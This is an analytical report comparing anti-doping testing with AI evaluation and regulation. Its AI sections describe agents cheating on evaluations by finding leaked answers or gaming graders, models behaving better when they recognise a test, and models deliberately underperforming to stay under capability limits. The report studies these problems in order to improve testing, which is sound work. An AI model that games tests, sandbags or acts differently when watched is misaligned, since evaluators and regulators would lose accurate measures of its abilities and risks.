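*Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combines 34 studies that used methods like the two at Daegu. It estimates that 22.6% of competitive athletes in multi-sport studies had doped at some point, and 12.7% in studies of a single sport. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* gives a pooled past-year figure of 14.3% for competitive athletes. It also warns that definitions of doping varied and that few studies checked whether people followed the instructions. In those that did, an average of nearly 29% had not.

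Surveys from 2022 still put doping at high levels, with 21% among athletes at the Commonwealth Games and 39% at the Spanish athletics championships, according to a summary of Willison (2025), in *One in five Commonwealth Games athletes admitted to doping*. WADA and the Spanish agency said that another way of analysing the answers gave lower figures, which repeats the argument over Daegu.

These studies can't show whether doping has declined since 2011. The drop from 43.6% at a world championship to 14.3% across dozens of studies could be due entirely to differences in athletes and methods. Ulrich and colleagues suggest repeating their original survey at a current international event, which would be much more informative.

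### What deters athletes?

A regime can reduce doping without catching anyone if athletes expect to be caught. Lauritzen and Solheim cite an estimate that punishment deters people only if they think they have at least a 30% chance of being punished. Deterrence therefore depends on what athletes believe about the tests, but Lauritzen and Solheim say research on how deterrence works in practice is lacking.

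Worldwide totals can't show whether more testing deters doping. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of samples rose by 35%, from 206,391 to 278,047, while positives rose by only 6%, from 2,549 to 2,702. The positive rate fell from 1.24% to 0.97%. Lauritzen and Solheim suggest that the extra tests may have deterred athletes, but the rate would also have fallen if agencies had used the extra tests on low-risk athletes, or if dopers had become better at avoiding detection.

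Surveys offer some evidence that testing deters doping. Regularly tested athletes are more likely to say that testing deters them, while athletes who doubt that the tests work see them as a weak deterrent. However, these surveys measure attitudes, and an athlete who has never considered doping can sincerely say that testing is a deterrent.

Better targeting has clearer results, at least for detection. *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* (2018) reports that information from biological passports helped testers choose whom to test and led to more positives for EPO and similar drugs. The finding does not show that this discouraged other athletes from doping, though catching more dopers should.

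The blood study comes closer to testing this, because athletics introduced the passport in 2011. Faiss and colleagues expected blood doping to fall by 2013. Their estimate for endurance athletes went from 18% to 15%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A rough calculation from their confidence intervals allows for anything from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about two, so the study doesn't show whether the passport worked. It also had no comparison group, and the first measurement came from the year the passport began, when athletes may already have changed their behaviour.

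None of these studies isolates the effect of longer bans. Common rules make sport fairer, but make it harder to find out which rules work. The 2027 Code, for example, will change several penalties for all signatories on the same day, so if doping then rises or falls, there will be no similar group under the old penalties for comparison.

### What would isolate the effect of layering?

When a sport hands its testing to an outside body, researchers have a chance to compare it with sports that don't. Weightlifting's programme, which the ITA runs, looks like a success at first sight:

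| Year | Samples | Athletes tested | Positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,192 | 1,039 | 28 |
| 2024 | 3,324 | 1,078 | 14 |
| 2025 | 3,068 | 1,150 | 7 |

The figures come from IWF and its previous report, IWF (2025). Positives halved twice while the amount of testing hardly changed, so a cut in testing cannot explain the fall. Deterrence could, but so could new drugs that the tests miss, or poorer targeting. The figures include no years before the ITA took over and no sport that kept its own testing, and they cover only the lifters in this programme. In 2024, the programme found 14 positives worldwide, while India's national agency found 43 among weightlifters in India, 6.5% of its samples from the sport.

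A convincing study would measure doping in the same way before and after the change, and do the same in a similar sport that made no change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doping falls from 20% to 12% in the sport that hands over its testing, and from 20% to 15% in the other. The estimated effect of the handover is the difference between the two falls:

(20 − 12) − (20 − 15) = 3 percentage points

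Data from the first sport alone would suggest an effect of eight points. In a better test, several federations could agree to hand over their testing and draw lots to decide which goes first, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned its plants at random.

The surveys would have to be large. If each survey used the birthday method with 1,200 athletes, the margin of error on a drop from 20% to 15% would be about 5.4 points, so researchers could easily miss the drop. Quadrupling the sample would halve the margin, but Daegu had only 1,841 athletes. Researchers would need to combine several events or accept that they could detect only big changes.

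Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would show only the effect of using an outside tester, which is one part of a layered regime, because the sport would have had the same Code, accredited laboratories and WADA right of appeal before and after the handover.

Testing layering as a whole would require comparing it with separate rulebooks or a single regulator. There is no worldwide baseline from before the Code took effect in 2004, since the earliest survey in Sagoe and colleagues' review dates from 2002 and covered German athletes. The American professional leagues are outside the Code today, but they differ from Olympic sports in pay, seasons and penalties, any of which could affect doping.

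American horse racing may offer a better opportunity, because Texas kept its races outside the national Authority's jurisdiction while other states came under it. Researchers could compare changes in Texas with changes in similar states, but they would have to account for Texas having chosen to stay out. The comparison would also still depend on test results, because researchers can't survey horses as they can human athletes.

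## Whether AI evaluations can serve as a common test

Anti-doping bodies can accept one another's bans because two accredited laboratories should get the same result from the same urine sample. AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, are not yet that consistent. Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks and report very different scores, even if neither makes a mistake.

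### What has to match

Many evaluations now test agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Before two evaluators can compare their results, they need to agree on at least these points:

| What to fix | How a difference can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model version | A developer may update a model without changing its name |
| Instructions | Rewording a question can change the answer |
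| Tools | An agent with internet access can look things up |
| Number of attempts | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
| Time and computing budget | An agent may finish a task only if it can work for long enough |
| Scoring | A loose automatic check can accept a wrong solution |

Even specialists can miss differences in how evaluators run the same test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used to let agents go online during SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while other evaluators did not. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the test's documentation set no clear rule, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading logs that other evaluators had published.

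*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out four requirements for evaluations that governments rely on. The result should hold within the test itself (internal validity) and be informative about the model's behaviour elsewhere (external validity). Another team should get the same result from the same materials (reproducibility), and other institutions should be able to run the test without rebuilding it (portability).

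Shared software helps with portability, and publishing the code and settings helps with reproducibility, but external validity is harder to achieve. For example, Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests but did not account for users removing the model's safeguards, which is cheap to do. Other laboratories could have reproduced Meta's result and still underestimated the risk.

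### One attempt or ten

Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

One evaluator could therefore report 20% and another 89%, and both would be right. The relevant figure depends on the danger. A criminal trying to break into a network needs only one success in ten tries. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions needs it to be right every time, and this model would get all ten right in about one of every ten million sets of ten.

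Nobody can convert a model's single-attempt score into its ten-attempt score from the average alone. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest averages 20%, but giving it ten attempts would not raise its score. Evaluators need to publish results for each task to make the conversion possible.

Even the best models can score much lower when they have to answer consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be correct across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question.

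Two evaluators using identical methods can also get different scores by chance. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, one run has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so one evaluator could easily report 53% and the other 67%. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 1,000 attempts.

### The joint testing exercises

Governments have been trying to align their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

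The Network ran its first joint testing exercise in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A common test that used only English could pass a model that is unsafe for much of the world.

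The third exercise, published in July 2025, focused on agents. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that it covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI lists the same nine participants for the third exercise as for the second. The US is not on either list, a notable gap because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American.

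These exercises aimed to improve testing methods rather than rank models. For that purpose, the most useful figure is how much scores differ when institutes separately run the same test on the same model. A difference of ten points on a 50-task test could be chance. If it persisted over thousands of attempts, the institutes would have to look for a difference in their set-ups, such as a tool that only some of them gave the model.

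The US has been more active in drafting common practices. CAISI hosted Network members and companies in San Diego in December 2025, where a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations emerged. CAISI (2026) says the consensus reflects much of its own work, including draft practices it had released for public comment. It also promises to keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the Network, so members may want different things from a shared method. The Network had completed its first guidance on best practice by the time its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is a step towards a common method, but it is closer to WADA's optional guidelines than to the International Standards that laboratories must follow.

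### Leaked answers and agents that cheat

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions. This is hard to prove from a score alone, but an impossibly high one is a clue. MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that a model therefore can't score much above 93% without cheating. Leading models' scores rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting them. So even without leaks, an old test eventually stops distinguishing between good models.

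Agents with internet access can also find answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up answers. The models' performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked a website that hosted many of the tests.

CAISI searched its own past evaluations for cheating in 2025. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, distinguish between finding the solution somewhere, which they call solution contamination, and exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which they call grader gaming. These are the shares of all attempts in which cheating produced a success:

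| Test | Type of task | Solution contamination | Grader gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Security puzzles | 0.3% | None reported |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Exploiting known vulnerabilities | None reported | 4.8% |

The figures in the first two rows are reassuring, but the last is large enough that it could distort a score. If an agent honestly solved 20% of the tasks, gaining another 4.8 points by cheating would raise its score by almost a quarter. All the figures are lower bounds because they include only the cheating that CAISI found, and they come from models that are now at least a year old.

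Newer models may cheat more. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of widely used tests that no model could pass without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Cheating makes comparisons unfair, because a model that does a task as intended can score lower than one that doesn't.

CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and what the test actually measured, regardless of what the model may have understood about the rules. This seems right for a common test, because a score obtained through a loophole is equally misleading whatever the reason for it. But the definition depends on the evaluator's intentions, which are not always clear. One of CAISI's own instructions, for example, banned research that its staff considered legitimate.

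CAISI has since rewritten its instructions, taken its coding tests offline and restricted its cybersecurity tests to approved websites. It also uses several AI models to read the logs and flag suspicious ones for people to check. But an agent that will have internet access in real use may be more capable than an offline test suggests.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models write during an evaluation that they are being tested. If such a model also behaves better when it detects a test, its results will be too favourable, as Volkswagen's laboratory emissions results were.

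An example with invented numbers shows how badly this could mislead evaluators. A model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of a certain kind. It recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, so evaluators observe misbehaviour in only 2% of tests:

0.2 × 10% = 2%

Suppose a model behaves unsafely 10% of the time, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will behave unsafely in 2% of them. If its successor is the same except that it recognises 95% of tests, the figure falls to 0.5%. The developer could then report a 75% improvement in safety even though behaviour in real use had not changed.

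A model that says it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, and a model may recognise a test without saying so. Counting such remarks is therefore only a rough guide to how awareness of testing affects behaviour. The problem will probably get worse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of evaluations and expects the main current methods of checking whether models behave as intended to decline (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

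### A speed limit based on perplexity

A measure that does not depend on how a model behaves in a test would avoid some of these problems. Pachocki (2026) proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and cross each one only after people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

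On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

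Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*)

A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69, and lower values are better. Researchers usually measure log-perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. They also call it pretraining loss.

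*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the score has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

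The measure can register general progress, including progress towards abilities that nobody has thought to test, and an agent cannot raise it by searching the web or exploiting a scoring flaw. But nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score, so it is not obvious how much danger a limit of 0.70 would allow.

Companies' scores are also not comparable as they stand. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its figure. Imagine two models that predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. One company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180:

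120 ÷ 130 ≈ 0.92

120 ÷ 180 ≈ 0.67

Only the second company would have crossed a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the companies would also need to use the same text. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on its own code. A shared text would have to stay out of every company's training data, and some models might still do better on it just because their developers trained them on more similar text.

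Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called pretraining loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, describes the drawbacks in detail.

The first is that pretraining loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. Kaplan compared OpenAI models using a combined capability score:

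| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A company could also evade the limit, at almost no cost, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. And the limit would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

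The first objection rules out using perplexity alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was plainly a much better model than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, yet their pretraining scores were close. But Pachocki never proposed using only perplexity, and Kaplan wants to keep it alongside measures of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

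The second objection is more debatable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, although he agrees that a company could easily game it on purpose. Companies normally want high marks, so evaluators look for inflated scores. Under a limit where a good score could stop a company from training its next model, the company would have a reason to do badly, and evaluators would have to look for hidden ability instead.

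A combined capability score would include the gains from reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for placing models and tests on a single scale, even when different models have taken different tests. That would help when old tests need replacing. But the combined score can only be as good as the tests behind it, and a company that wanted a low score could make its model deliberately underperform on those too.

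Perplexity seems useful for tracking one company's progress, and a sudden fall could be a reason for closer testing. It is not ready to be a limit that applies equally to several companies.

### What better testing could fix

Secret test sets are the best protection against leaked answers. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, published only about a fifth of their questions. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, such as the wrong answers in MMLU. It also may not last, because when a model runs on its developer's servers, every test sends the questions to the developer. Evaluators would need strict rules on what developers may keep, and a steady supply of new questions.

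Blind checks could expose careless evaluators. WADA sends laboratories samples disguised as athletes' urine. A standard-setter for AI could similarly mix logs that contain known cheating into an evaluator's work, or send the evaluator the same model twice under different names. It could also include tasks with no honest solution to see whether the evaluator notices suspicious successes. WADA can prepare a sample that contains a known drug, but nobody can prepare a model whose full abilities are known. These checks would therefore show whether evaluators find what the standard-setter planted, but not whether they miss anything else.

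Repeated testing reduces the effect of chance, and AI evaluators can repeat tests more easily than drug testers can. A urine sample runs out, but evaluators can test the same version of a model as often as they can afford, as long as the developer keeps it available. Repetition does not correct an error that all the tests share. If ten institutes use a task with the same loophole, they may all report the same wrong score, and their agreement will make it look more reliable.

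None of these remedies would stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test, or a developer from holding back the model's abilities. They also leave failures harder to interpret than successes. An honest success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may mean only that the evaluator wrote poor instructions, allowed too little time or tested a model that was underperforming. Paskov and colleagues recommend that evaluators try hard to bring out a model's abilities, including by training it further, but evaluators can never be certain that nobody else will get better results from it.

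A regulator could reasonably restrict a model because a trusted evaluator abroad had shown that the model could carry out a serious cyberattack. If the same evaluator reported that the model had failed to carry one out, the regulator would need to know how many attempts the evaluator had made, with what tools and with how much help from the developer, before treating the result as evidence of safety.

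## Who could set and enforce shared AI evaluation standards

In 2026, several American states passed laws on independent AI evaluation, the European Commission gained new powers under the EU AI Act, and companies and researchers proposed various central bodies. Few of these schemes cover all six functions of a testing regime.

Two of the proposals would create an American body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of US securities brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, outlined one in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) presents a more detailed version. An older plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023), would create an international organisation to certify countries.

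| Law or plan | Writes the rules | Tests | Decides | Penalises | Hears appeals | Checks the enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU | Developers; the Commission can too | Commission | Commission | EU courts | No separate body |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU | Mostly developers | National authorities | National authorities | National courts | Commission |
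| Illinois audit law | State | Independent auditors | State | State | Courts | No separate body |
| California SB 813 | State, for evaluators only | Approved evaluators, if a developer hires one | Nobody | Nobody, but evaluators can lose approval | Not applicable | State agency checks evaluators |
| White House accord | Companies and White House | Companies and their auditors | Company boards | Nobody | Nobody | A promised committee |
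| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, with federal agencies | The body | Later, no US release without a pass | Not stated | Federal government |
| Thomas's version | The body, with its supervisor's approval | The body | The body | The body; the supervisor in serious cases | The body's board, the supervisor, then a court | The supervisor |
| Trager plan | International organisation | Countries | Countries | Countries, including through trade | Not settled | International organisation |

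Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems and the Trager plan have one rulebook, several enforcers and a central check on those enforcers. The American schemes mostly either give nearly everything to one body or have no penalties.

### Duties now and duties later

Many of the new laws have yet to require anything of developers. These are the main dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already in force | California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework |
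| Since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2027 | California's SB 813 takes effect |
| 2 August 2027 | EU deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| By 1 January 2028 | California must publish its criteria for approving evaluators |
| 2028 | Annual audits begin in Illinois |
| 1 January 2029 | California bars unregistered AI auditors from audits the law covers |

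The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses two structures. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission is close to a single regulator. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

National authorities do most of the enforcement for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The developer usually does the first check itself and can then sell the system throughout the EU. If a national authority later restricts a dangerous system, the other countries and the Commission normally have three months to object. If nobody objects, every country has to act against the system. Otherwise, the Commission settles the dispute. Any country can act first under these rules, whereas in the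 diesel scandal Germany had to wait for Italy to deal with a car that Italy had approved.

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law names no authority to approve them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

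Connecticut's law, passed in May, sets up a voluntary pilot in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five evaluators to check AI systems against the state's risk standards. A company that passes can use the result in its defense if someone sues it. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether such evaluators would be useful.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, regulates AI evaluators but does not require developers to hire them. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for approving evaluators and procedures for suspending them. An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the senator who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.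 A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission and had the state develop minimum safety standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the removal of both provisions in August. It still opposed the two bills because it feared a California-specific regime while national and international standards were being developed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the bills.

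The amendments left California with a way to approve evaluators but no common test for them to use. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Unless the working groups required by the law agree on shared ones, two approved evaluators could test the same model in incompatible ways. However, the law directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

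### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a one-page accord titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

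The accord sets a standard but states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026).

Rivals have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they can complain only about the ones they can see, and an auditor's report on a company's controls goes to that company's own board. Companies can also choose auditors who look for different things, so one clean report may mean much less than another.

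The accord may lead to firmer requirements. Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", and Trump promised a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

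Earlier in the year, the US government had imposed penalties without an agreed standard. Thomas recounts that after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. The government can evidently stop a model, but a developer could not have known beforehand which test it had to pass.

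### Three bills in Congress

Three bills pending in early December would put that power on a regular footing. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
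- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

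None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a sharp change from the original FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with uniform national standards, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules (summarised in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan cosponsored that version.

Under the new bills, Illinois could keep its annual audits, and a developer might have to satisfy a federal regulator and several states. States could act when the federal government was too lenient, but developers would face duplicate testing unless regulators accepted a common audit report and made their own decisions based on it, as the medical device regulators do.

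### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Many of the American schemes rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates. The idea is related to "regulatory markets", a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Under her proposal, the government licenses private regulators and holds them accountable for safety standards, and AI developers must pay these regulators to oversee them. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a version called "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation.

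The argument for letting evaluators compete has three steps:

- Lawmakers understand AI systems less well than developers do, and rules written into law soon go out of date.
- Private evaluators are closer to the technology, and competition pushes them to improve their methods.
- Therefore the government should say what outcome it wants and let evaluators compete to find the best way of checking it.

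The first step is hard to dispute after a year in which leading developers released new models every few weeks. The second depends on who chooses the evaluator. A hospital choosing an evaluator for an AI system it plans to buy wants to know the system's faults, but a developer that needs a certificate before it can sell the system may prefer an evaluator that is quick, cheap and lenient.

LawAI makes this objection to the current IVO schemes, under which developers would typically select and pay their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare these evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

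A developer might choose a strict evaluator if customers, insurers or courts ignored certificates from lenient ones. But customers, insurers and courts would need to know which evaluators were lenient, and they might find out only after an accident. SB 813 bars evaluators from accepting payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator that fails a model still risks losing the developer's next contract.

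The main schemes answer the questions of who approves, chooses and pays like this:

| Scheme | Approves evaluators | Chooses one for each job | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State agency | Developer | Developer, at market rates |
| Connecticut pilot | State consumer protection department | Typically the developer | Typically the developer |
| Original FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Typically the developer | Typically the developer |
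| Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) | Federal clearing house | Clearing house | Pool of fees from companies that opt in |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Designation and oversight body | Separate fund administrator | Pool of compulsory company fees |

Under the proposals in the last two rows, developers would not choose their own evaluators. In the Federation of American Scientists' plan, the clearing house would accredit auditors, collect the fees and assign auditors to audits. Kalkar and colleagues would split these jobs between two bodies. One would decide which evaluators were qualified, and the other, an independently governed administrator, would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it. Neither developers nor evaluators would help run the fund, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget.

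Compulsory fees seem essential. If companies can opt out, those with the most to hide can do so, and the others can threaten to follow. The US has precedents for such fees. Public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products.

Kalkar and colleagues would also reserve part of the fund for repeating evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The Gujarat experiment, whose reform included re-checks, suggests that such a reserve matters. Evaluators would benefit from a well-funded market, and Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in this field. Their case for taking the choice away from developers does not depend on that interest, but others should probably decide how large the fund should be.

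Evaluators could still compete under central assignment. The administrator could give more work to those whose results were confirmed when someone else repeated the test. This would reward accuracy instead of leniency, provided that the tests were repeatable.

A pool also needs rules for cases where a developer withholds information. Otherwise, the developer could still limit what the evaluator sees, even without choosing the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an evaluator should be able to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

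LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. That gives the insurer a much better incentive to assess risk accurately than a fee would. The incentive is weaker for a catastrophe that costs more than the policy limit or the insurer's whole capital, because the insurer would not bear the rest of the loss.

### A FINRA for AI

None of these funding plans specifies what the evaluators should test. Hassabis proposes that a new Standards Body decide this, with federal supervision and funding mostly from industry. It would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks and test them for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

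Under Demis Hassabis' proposal, developers would at first voluntarily share their models with a testing body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any model, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the US. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among developers. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body working before the end of the year.

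The idea had support inside the government too. Days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under that plan, the body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA.

Thomas fills in much of what these outlines leave out. Any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join a body that would write rules and test compliance. A supervising agency would approve the rules and could impose its own if the body failed to write one the agency had asked for. Developers could appeal a decision to the body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

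Thomas argues that a self-regulatory organisation combines the speed and expertise of industry with public control. A good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't let ordinary agencies pay such salaries. Thomas concedes that a direct regulator could have the same advantages if Congress granted them, but Congress has repeatedly granted them to self-regulatory organisations and never to an agency.

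The body's income would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power. Suppose it employed 300 engineers, and that the spending covered by the levy were $300 billion a year, an invented figure:

$300 million ÷ $300 billion = 0.1%

A levy on computing would also spread the cost. If the accord's six signatories instead split it equally, each would provide about 17% of the body's budget, almost three times the share of WADA's budget that the United States provides, and one company could seriously damage the body by refusing to pay. Under the levy, a developer's influence over the body would depend much less on its own contribution.

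### Objections to copying FINRA

The companies would pay for the body and help write its rules, so it might come to serve them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a proposal published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that FINRA's public board members must outnumber those from industry. They also report concerns that conflicts of interest among the public members can gradually shift a board's priorities.

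FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so industry needs only two public governors on its side to have a majority. Thomas would give independent members a similar majority and let the companies elect their representatives jointly, so that no company had a guaranteed seat. Thomas would also require new independent members to win majority support from both the industry members and the existing independent members. This should produce members the companies respect, but it also lets the companies block anyone they expect to be tough on them.

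Thomas expects competition between developers to help with enforcement, because each rule burdens some companies more than others, and the least burdened will want it enforced. That seems right when companies disagree about a rule, but competition doesn't help when every company would benefit from a weaker test.

In the horseracing cases, American courts questioned how much power Congress can constitutionally give private bodies. Thomas would meet this objection by letting the supervising agency approve rules, change them within limits and enforce them itself.

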